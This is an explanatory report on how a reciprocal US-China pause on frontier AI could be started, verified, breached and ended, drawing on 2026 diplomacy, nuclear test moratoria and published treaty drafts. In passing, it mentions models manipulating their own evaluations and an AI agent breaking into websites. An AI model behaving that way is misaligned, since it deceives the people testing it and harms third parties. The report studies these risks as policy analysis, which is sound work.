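# Defining the rival conduct that starts, breaks or ends a reciprocal AI pause

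## What is a reciprocal AI pause, and where do the United States and China stand?

In a reciprocal AI pause, two rival states each halt or limit frontier AI development (work on the most capable AI systems of the day) on condition that the other does the same. The two states here are the United States and China, the leading AI powers. No such pause is in force.

In a reciprocal pause, a government restrains its own companies only as long as a rival does the same. That condition is the difficult part, because the government has to know which of the rival's acts satisfy it, which violate it, and how the government may respond. If the terms are too loose, one side can keep building while the other waits. Terms that are too vague can also make a harmless act look like cheating and end a pause that both sides wanted to keep.

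### Joining, breaching, withdrawing and resuming

A state joins when it does what the terms require for the pause to begin. The terms may require a signature or an action, such as shutting down a large training run and letting the other side check. A government can sign without stopping, or stop before it has signed anything.

A breach is conduct that violates an obligation of the pause, not just any conduct the rival dislikes. Withdrawal is a formal exit, usually after a notice period, and is not a breach if the state follows the exit rules. Resumption is the lawful restart of the restricted work. It can follow a breach by the other side or the success of the pause, for instance when both governments agree that safety methods are now adequate for the systems they are meant to control.

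Breach and withdrawal are easy to confuse, and confusing them can do harm. Suppose that Beijing gives six months' notice of withdrawal and Washington treats the notice as a breach. American labs restart the same day, Chinese labs follow, and the two governments lose the six months they had set aside for talks. Or suppose that one Chinese company slightly exceeds the training limit once. That is a breach if China answers for the company, which is a separate question, but China is still a party with all its obligations, and the terms may entitle Washington only to an explanation.

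A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the wording of a pause agreement. The United States and China agree on 1 January that neither will train a model above a fixed size. In March, an American satellite photographs builders in northern China pouring concrete for a very large data center.

Whether a photograph of a large data center under construction in China shows a breach depends on the terms of the agreement. If the agreement limits only training, the construction is permitted, because data centers also serve customers, store records and run existing models, and China never promised to stop building them. If the agreement also lets either side ask about any new site above a certain size, the construction is still permitted but counts as suspicious, which means it opens an inquiry that China must answer. If the parties froze all large data center construction on 1 January, the same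 construction is a breach even before anyone installs a chip.

### What a pause could limit

Modern AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the model does its task well. Training needs specialized chips, which are kept in data centers that supply electricity and cooling. To compare stocks of different chips, analysts usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia.

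Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate 100,000 of them would finish the job in about five weeks, and 10,000 would need nearly a year. This matters for a pause, because a cap on FLOP applies to a total that nobody can see from outside. A modest cluster that runs for a long time can reach the same total as a huge one that runs briefly.

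Three other things affect how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap on compute restricts developers less as research continues. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often on a small set of specialized examples, can add new skills with a fraction of the original compute. Inference, which is running a trained model, uses the same chips as training, and a model often does better on a problem when it has more inference time.

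An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, distinguishes limits on development inputs, such as compute, from rules that make companies hold back finished models for safety tests. Only limits on inputs slow the growth of capabilities, so a state that accepts a six-month release delay has not paused in the sense used here, though its rival might be tempted to count the delay as a pause.

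States would watch much of this through national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own remote monitoring: satellites that take optical, infrared and radar images, and stations or aircraft that collect signals. The term entered treaties in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify missile limits by these means and not to interfere with each other's monitoring. A state can monitor this way without permission to enter the other's territory. It works well for finding large, fixed objects such as construction sites, power lines and rows of cooling units. It generally won't show whether the chips inside a data center are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn that, a state would need inspectors, the operator's cooperation or an informant.

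### Treaty, pledge and parallel restraint

The word "breach" carries different weight according to the kind of commitment.

A state that violates a binding treaty breaks international law. If it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose (a material breach), the other party to a two-state treaty may suspend or end the treaty. A minor or unproven violation does not release the accusing state from its own duties. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it slow to approve and hard to amend as the technology changes.

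A political pledge creates expectations without legal duties. A government that breaks one loses trust, and perhaps standing with third countries, but the other side needs no legal grounds to drop its own half. Pledges are quick to make but often vague. For example, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as an agreement that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to settle which operations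 count as major. If either accused the other of breaking the understanding, outsiders would have no text to check the accusation against.

Under parallel unilateral restraint, the two governments make no joint commitment. Each limits its own companies and announces that it will continue as long as the other does. If one restarts, it has at most gone back on its own announcement, and the other no longer has a reason to wait. Such restraint can begin or end overnight. This report still covers it because it is conditional. The proposal in ChinaTalk is unconditional, since its author argues that the United States could slow down by itself and keep its lead without an agreement with China. Such a policy needs no triggers, because nothing China does would start or stop it.

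### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress and countries to cooperate. The American and Chinese governments were by then discussing AI, but on a much smaller scale. Their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks. In September 2026 they discussed AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

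Xi then visited Washington for a summit with Trump. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

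The summit produced two agreed items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) sets the American and Chinese texts side by side, and they nearly match. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage limits chips, training or data centers.

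Even the purpose of the channel is undefined. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into websites in either country. Such an accident is very different from a suspected breach of a pause, but a channel that works for accidents could also be used to ask about an unexplained building site. Two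 governments that cannot agree on what counts as an accident would also struggle to define a violation.

Bessent set out the plans for November in a speech on the 10th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and that he mentioned the direct channel again. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel was working. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later the presidents met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts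 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The results were limited; besides the understanding on military decisions, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for data center construction in the United States. Such construction, the ambiguous act in the invented case, is therefore American policy for now. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted by VOA.

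The presidents themselves discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue created in September held a separate session in November or whether the incident channel has begun to operate. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not contradict him. The guardrails could in principle grow into limits on development, but they are still undefined.

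### How large is the American lead?

Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. The lead also determines how long the United States could stay paused while it waits for proof that China has cheated.

Estimates of the American lead in AI differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to a ChinaTalk article. Because that figure is based on release dates, and American companies often keep their best models unreleased for months while Chinese companies tend to publish quickly, the article adds about two months, for a lead of roughly nine. Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two, CBS News reported. He gave no method and was arguing against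 sharing technology at the time, so his estimate deserves less weight than Epoch's.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that starts from compute. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should alone give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that China recovers about half of this, 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The calculation relies on scarce evidence, and its main input could change. Anthropic says that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, although it also expects attackers to find ways round them.

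If the United States stopped completely while China secretly kept training at its old pace, a US lead of seven months would be gone in seven months. If American intelligence took three months to notice, an inquiry took two and the labs needed one to restart, the United States would restart with one month of its lead left. With an 18-month lead, it would have a year left.

The seven-month case is probably too pessimistic about the United States' position. If China cheated, the United States would have stopped releasing new models for it to learn from. Once China had learned what it could from the old ones, it would have to rely on its own research and its smaller stock of chips, some of which it would have to use in secret. If IFP is about right, that would slow China considerably.

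China has no lead to protect it while a suspected violation is investigated. If it paused in good faith while American labs continued in secret, it would fall further behind from the first day, and the gap would grow with every month of investigation. A procedure slow enough to be fair could therefore be acceptable to the United States but not to China.

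## What makes a trigger usable?

Under the terms of a pause, a trigger is an event or finding that starts the pause, opens an inquiry, permits a response or ends the pause. China would lose ground during every month of investigation, so it has reason to want fast triggers that need little interpretation. Few signs of AI development are that clear, and the clearest tend to have other faults.

A usable trigger has to pass five tests. It should track the danger the pause is meant to prevent. Building permits are easy to count, but a trigger based on them would often fire on ordinary commercial data centers. Both sides should also be able to observe it. If only American intelligence can see it, Beijing has to take Washington's word for it, and Washington may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source.

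The sign has to appear early enough to act on. How early depends on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to gain a significant advantage after deciding to break or leave the pause. If breakout takes six months, a sign that appears in the fifth month is nearly useless.

A trigger should be hard to hide and hard to stage. Staging matters most at the start of a pause, when a government could switch off an obsolete cluster on camera and claim to have joined. Outsiders can also stage triggers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that someone who wanted limits to stay in place could cause AI incidents on purpose, and someone who wanted a pause to collapse could do the same. Both governments should also interpret the trigger the same way, including officials who take office long after the negotiators have left.

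These tests conflict. Finke, writing about the conditions for lifting limits, finds that accuracy generally trades off against verifiability, and the same holds for signs of a breach. Because the danger lies in what a model can do, a trigger could name an ability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers without human help. But Finke points out that nobody has a definition of such abilities that would withstand determined attempts to get round it. Training compute is easier to measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base one of their verification schemes on it, but acknowledge that it is only sometimes a proxy for risk.

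Early signs are also the most ambiguous. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. A government that treats construction as its trigger gains those months of warning but will often be wrong about what the data center is for. If it waits for a finished model, it can be surer of what happened, but it may be too late to respond. Both sides need a published list of signs to interpret them the same way, but a cheater can learn from that list what to conceal.

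### A number or a standard

If the agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, both sides can interpret the rule the same way. But a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be allowed and one of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be a breach, although the two models would be almost equally capable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives no exact figure for "large-scale" computing, partly because small differences in compute tend to produce small differences in performance.

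So the threshold is a convention, and developers would train models just below it and improve them in ways it doesn't measure, such as better algorithms. One company might also stop at 9 × 10²⁵ and give the model to a second company, which would continue training and count that as a new run. The agreement would have to specify whether to add the two companies' compute together. Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the displacement of warships and the size of their guns, and which several parties violated outright or in spirit.

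A numerical limit is also only as clear as the method used to measure it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, according to PolicyArchive's *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (1987), but they still quarreled over compliance. In March 1987, days after President Reagan accused Moscow of violating testing treaties, Pravda accused the United States of ignoring the limits on blast size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Violates A-Test Pacts, Soviets Claim* (1987). Reagan had earlier invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion with their own instruments, according to the Reagan Library (1985).

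The alternative is a general standard, such as "credible evidence of dangerous development". It can cover cases that a numerical threshold would miss, such as a new method that makes small training runs dangerous. But governments could disagree about who must find the evidence credible, and about whether "development" begins with a research paper or with the training run. Their judgment will also depend on whether they want to leave the pause: they will accept weak evidence if they do and find reasons to doubt strong evidence if they don't.

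In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that both countries agree in advance on warning signs, including rapid growth in the AI research that AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in compute use. Specified development steps would slow or stop when these signs show a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. The signs would appear early and track the danger well, but most are visible only from inside a lab, and "rapid" and "unusual" would still need figures. It might therefore be best to use a numerical threshold to open an inquiry and a standard to guide the judgment that follows, though this would be slower than either side would like.

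### False alarms

A false alarm is a sign of breach that appears although the rival has complied. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 5% of rivals cheat, and that a certain sign, say an unexplained jump in a site's power use, appears in 80% of cheating cases and in 10% of innocent ones. Of 1,000 rivals, 50 cheat, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 comply, but 95 of them show it too. The chance that a rival showing the sign has cheated is

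P(cheating | sign) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

About 70% of accusations would be false, even though the sign sounds fairly reliable, because innocent rivals far outnumber cheaters. Requiring a second sign with the same error rates raises the chance that an accused rival is cheating from about 30% to about 77%, provided the two signs are independent. This means that an innocent rival who shows the first sign is no more likely than any other innocent rival to show the second, and the same holds among cheaters.

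| Evidence | Cheaters who show it (of 50) | Innocents who show it (of 950) | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent signs | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two signs, where half the innocents with the first also show the second | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Two signs that always appear together | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A government that believed 30% of rivals cheat would put the probability of cheating at 77% after a single sign. Washington and Beijing could agree about the power readings and how often they are misleading, yet still disagree about guilt because they began with different opinions of each other.

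Repeated checks make a false accusation more likely. If each quarterly check has a 10% false-alarm rate, an innocent party has a 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% chance of being accused at least once in three years. In a reciprocal pause each side checks the other, so there are 24 chances for a false alarm, and the probability that at least one innocent party is accused rises to about 92%. That probability is already 57% within the first year, so if the terms ended the pause automatically whenever the sign appeared, two honest governments would more likely than not lose it within twelve months.

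An automatic trigger of that kind makes sense only for signs that almost never give false alarms. If the same sign had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of cheating when it appeared would be about 98%. A weaker sign can automatically open an inquiry instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that a party with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or organization more closely.

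Negotiators could also require two independent signs before anyone may respond. That would cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% per check, and the chance of falsely accusing a given innocent party over three years from 72% to about 11%. But each check would catch 64% of cheaters instead of 80%, and those it missed would have another quarter before the next check, which is a long time if the American lead is about seven months.

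In practice, signs of a rival's conduct are often not independent. A satellite photograph of a new building and a record of its new power line come from the same construction project, so the second adds little evidence. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. But whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on employees who are willing and able to talk, so a state that could silence its engineers might defeat both.

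Dependence over time has a different effect. If an innocent site looks suspicious in March because of its design, it will look suspicious again in June. Fewer innocent parties would then ever be accused than the 72% figure implies, but the same ones would be accused repeatedly. An inquiry would help them more than repeating the same checks, provided that the explanation they gave in March was still accepted in June.

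### The nuclear test moratoria

The clearest precedents for triggers based on conduct come from nuclear testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of negotiations in Geneva, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". American tests stopped on 31 October, but the Soviet Union went on testing. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this relieved the United States of any obligation, though it would continue its suspension for the time being. An automatic trigger would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Instead, the Soviet tests soon stopped, and neither country openly tested again until September 1961.

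The American commitment lapsed at the end of 1959. Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. The Soviet pledge still stood. Moscow had promised in August 1959 not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959).

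France, which was not part of the talks, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. It was unclear whether France was one of "the Western Powers" and whether it could "resume" something it had never done. The Soviet Union did not press the point at first. After the fourth test Moscow Radio complained, but the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention it, according to Papers Past's *A-Test by France*. Three weeks later the delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened that the Soviet Union would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. He claimed that the United States and Britain encouraged the French tests and benefited from the results, which both denied, as The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961) reported.

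France did not test again that summer. On 28 August the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nevertheless told Ghana's president that Soviet tests would restart on 1 September because "the Western powers in the form of France are testing", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the President of Ghana* (1961). The American delegate replied in Geneva that France had not tested since Tsarapkin's warning. According to a chronology in the ICAAD archive of nuclear documents, Khrushchev argued that all NATO members pooled their test results.

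The French tests look more like a pretext than a cause. The CIA (1961) judged that the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the decision. American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had pursued design work since 1958, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department volume. None of that work broke the pledge, which covered only explosions. The United States had also continued its weapons research and laboratory experiments.

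Even explosions could go undetected, because seismographs, which record vibrations in the ground, could miss small underground blasts. The Spectator's *Test Case* (1961) reported that some American scientists suspected in July 1961 that the Soviet Union was muffling secret tests. The CIA still did not know whether they were right in September, after open testing had resumed.

The second moratorium had a simpler trigger. The Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join, but the United States refused. In March 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said that after the end of the month his country would hold off only until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The next day the Soviet Union declared itself free of its commitment without saying when, or whether, it would test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on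 Nuclear Testing*. It did not test, and after the Chernobyl accident later that month it extended the moratorium again, according to The Press' *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986).

In a secret memo of December 1986, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), five senior Soviet officials proposed resuming tests because the United States had continued testing, 23 times by their count, and further restraint might harm Soviet security. To put pressure on Washington, they suggested announcing that Soviet tests would begin only after the first American test of 1987. The United States had no intention of stopping, so this condition was almost sure to be met. The American test took place on 3 February, and the first Soviet test followed about three weeks later. The trigger set the date and helped Moscow blame Washington, but the officials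 had already concluded that testing should resume.

An American nuclear explosion met the criteria for a good trigger very well. Moscow did not need Washington to announce it. Pravda's count of American tests during the moratorium included four that the United States had not announced, according to a review hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Yet in both moratoria, governments treated the trigger as permission to test, which they could use at once, later or not at all.

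### Does any AI activity resemble a nuclear explosion?

Unlike an underground explosion, which happens at one moment and sends a shock across borders, a training run lasts for weeks or months inside a building. Baker and colleagues say that, among the inputs to AI, chips and electricity have a relatively large physical footprint, while data and algorithms have a small one. But Scher and Thiergart think a cheater might split one run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that it is difficult to identify training from power consumption.

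The public release of a model is closer to an explosion, since it has a date and everyone can see it. But release comes after training, and a government that wanted to hide a forbidden model would not release it.

Interference with the monitoring itself is probably the most usable trigger. If an agreement placed inspectors or sealed devices in data centers, turning the inspectors away or disconnecting a device would happen on a particular day, and both sides would know. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. In a similar case in 1987, shortly before Soviet nuclear tests resumed, the Soviets ordered American scientists to switch off their monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site for at least three days, as Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported.

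Such a trigger is still less certain than an explosion, because devices fail and a host may turn inspectors away to protect military secrets unrelated to AI. The nearest equivalent for joining a pause is a supervised shutdown of a declared cluster, which inspectors can confirm the day it happens. Neither event reveals anything about data centers the inspectors don't know about.

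## What do published drafts forbid, and when would they let development resume?

Researchers have drafted treaty terms that would stop the largest training runs. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter and would set a fixed cap on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists provisions for a "conditional" treaty, under which states would halt a model once official testers found its risks unacceptable.

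### What the MIRI draft forbids

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for the trillion-parameter model described earlier. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report it before it starts and give an international technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

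Anyone could keep using models that already exist, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They thought it impossible to stop people from using those models but feasible to prevent large modifications.

The lower cap on further training partly deals with companies that split one run between them, since the second company's share would count as further training. But no article requires successive runs on the same model to be added together. Inspectors would have to notice a long chain of small runs themselves, and only runs above 10²² FLOP need their approval.

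The draft also controls chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared by its government and open to monitoring by other parties. Chips count as a group if they share a site or a fast network connection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups and, where necessary, move them. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because such a small group is slow. On optimistic assumptions, it would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

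A cap on compute would still let developers get more out of each operation, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

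A state would break these rules by doing any of the forbidden things or by letting anyone in its jurisdiction do them. It would also break them by hiding chips from satellites or punishing a whistleblower.

The central ban, however, is on artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could show that a half-trained model met that definition. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorized development exceeding the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the size of the run. This makes accusations easier to settle, but if a company exceeded the limits with a harmless model, its government could face the most serious charge in the treaty, to which other states may respond with force as a last resort.

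### Why the limits are so low, and who may change them

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose banning training runs above a compute cap instead. They think a cap set too high could lead to human extinction, while one set too low would deprive the world of some useful technology. They therefore set the cap below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time.

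They also wanted room for better algorithms. By an estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after t years be worth

3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP

at the efficiency of the starting year, which comes to 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four years. The research restrictions are meant to slow this down, but a single discovery could use up much of the margin. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved a factor of about seven by itself, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

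The limits also have to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. If running a finished model could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would also have to police inference, which is more intrusive. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. Governments that adopted the draft later would have to reassess this, and might need controls on inference from the start.

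A low cap is easier to break in secret, though. On the authors' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years. The authors think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A model trained just past the lower cap would be much weaker than one trained just past the higher cap, but it would still be a breach, and the other government would still have to decide how to respond.

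Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses, and their draft sets out how to change them. The technical body proposes changes, and its director-general may impose urgent ones immediately when waiting would be a security risk. Urgent changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. If an unexpected discovery made small training runs dangerous, the director-general could lower the cap that day, but the change would lapse after 30 days if either government vetoed it. Neither government could raise the cap without the other. Countries outside the council may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them.

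### The compute cap and the conditional treaty

Miotti also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹, but applies it to the deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems as well as their development. Read literally, the ban would outlaw the large models that Scher and colleagues would let people keep. A government would have to forbid copies of open models that are already on private computers, and its rival could cite any surviving copy as a sign of bad faith.

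The drafts also measure computation in different units. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers often train with shorter, less precise numbers, so a company could argue that its 8-bit or 16-bit operations don't count in full. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Miotti's treaty would also ban AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of compute. It provides no test for human-level performance, so Washington and Beijing could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was legal.

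Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set it, and developers who exceeded it would have to submit to audits. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to halt its development. Training above the threshold would therefore be lawful, and a breach would mean evading the audit or continuing development after an adverse finding.

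It is uncertain how much development would have to stop. The provisions refer to the development of the model in question, but the Existential Risk Observatory, to which two of the three authors belong, describes the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes find its risks unacceptable. The first reading would stop one company's project, while the second would stop the AI industry in both countries. The provisions also contain no rule for disagreements between the institutes. If the American institute judged a Chinese model dangerous and the Chinese institute did not, China could say it had no duty to stop.

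The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Tolga Bilge's treaty blueprint would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the laboratory's. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would prohibit development that poses "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. They give no numerical threshold, so both the start and the end of the ban would depend on judgment.

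### Does one state's duty depend on the other's conduct?

None of the three main drafts is fully reciprocal. In the MIRI draft and in Miotti's treaty, a party must keep to the cap whether or not its rival does. In the conditional treaty, the duty to stop depends on what testers find in a model, not on whether a rival cheats. Similarly, under Wagman's warning signs, both countries would slow down because of a danger, not because one of them had broken a commitment. General treaty law offers some remedies for a material breach, but all three drafts are open to many states, so the simple rule for two-party treaties would not apply.

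Scher and colleagues chose this deliberately. They believe that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so if China cheated, an American program would add to the danger. Their remedies aim to stop the violator, starting with extra monitoring and sanctions. A reciprocal pause relies instead on each side's threat to build if the other does. They admit that leaders may still be drawn to that approach. A government that suspected a secret project abroad might weigh the danger from that project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

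The MIRI draft does give each country one way to retaliate without a finding of breach. Medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, need approval from both countries' inspectors, and the draft doesn't restrict the grounds for refusal. If Washington suspected that Beijing was hiding chips but couldn't prove it, its inspectors could stop approving Chinese runs, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American ones. Medium-sized training might then stop in both countries.

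The drafts also define the start of a pause poorly. Miotti's treaty takes effect 60 days after any two states ratify it. If the United States and Canada ratified it, American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones continued. The MIRI draft has no article on what brings it into force. Its appendix describes a hypothetical, gradual path in which the American and Chinese governments first exchange information, then notify each other of large training runs, then test verification methods and negotiate limits. It names no event that would move them from one stage to the next. An agreement for a reciprocal pause would have to name both countries and specify what each must do before the other is bound.

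### Ending a pause that has worked

Finke focuses on how an AI treaty would end, whereas most writing on AI treaties focuses on the restrictions. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey defines the success that would end it. They mainly regulate how a state may withdraw before the goal is reached.

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps, and compares conditions for raising it by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition captures a fall in the risks, and verifiability is whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it. The other two are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to states and whether a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties. Finke suggests that governments worried about AI would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and least about precedent.

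| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

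A fixed term is easy to verify because both sides can check the date, but the date doesn't measure the risk. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to expand. "Preparedness", the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. Expert consensus has no separate rating because Finke treats it as one way of judging preparedness.

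Some of these ratings look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. People would keep using existing models during the pause, so the parties could hardly wait for incidents to fall to zero. They would have to agree on a tolerable number and on who counts them. Even five years with few or no incidents would be weak evidence, as Finke acknowledges, because the models in use would be less capable than those the parties were about to allow.

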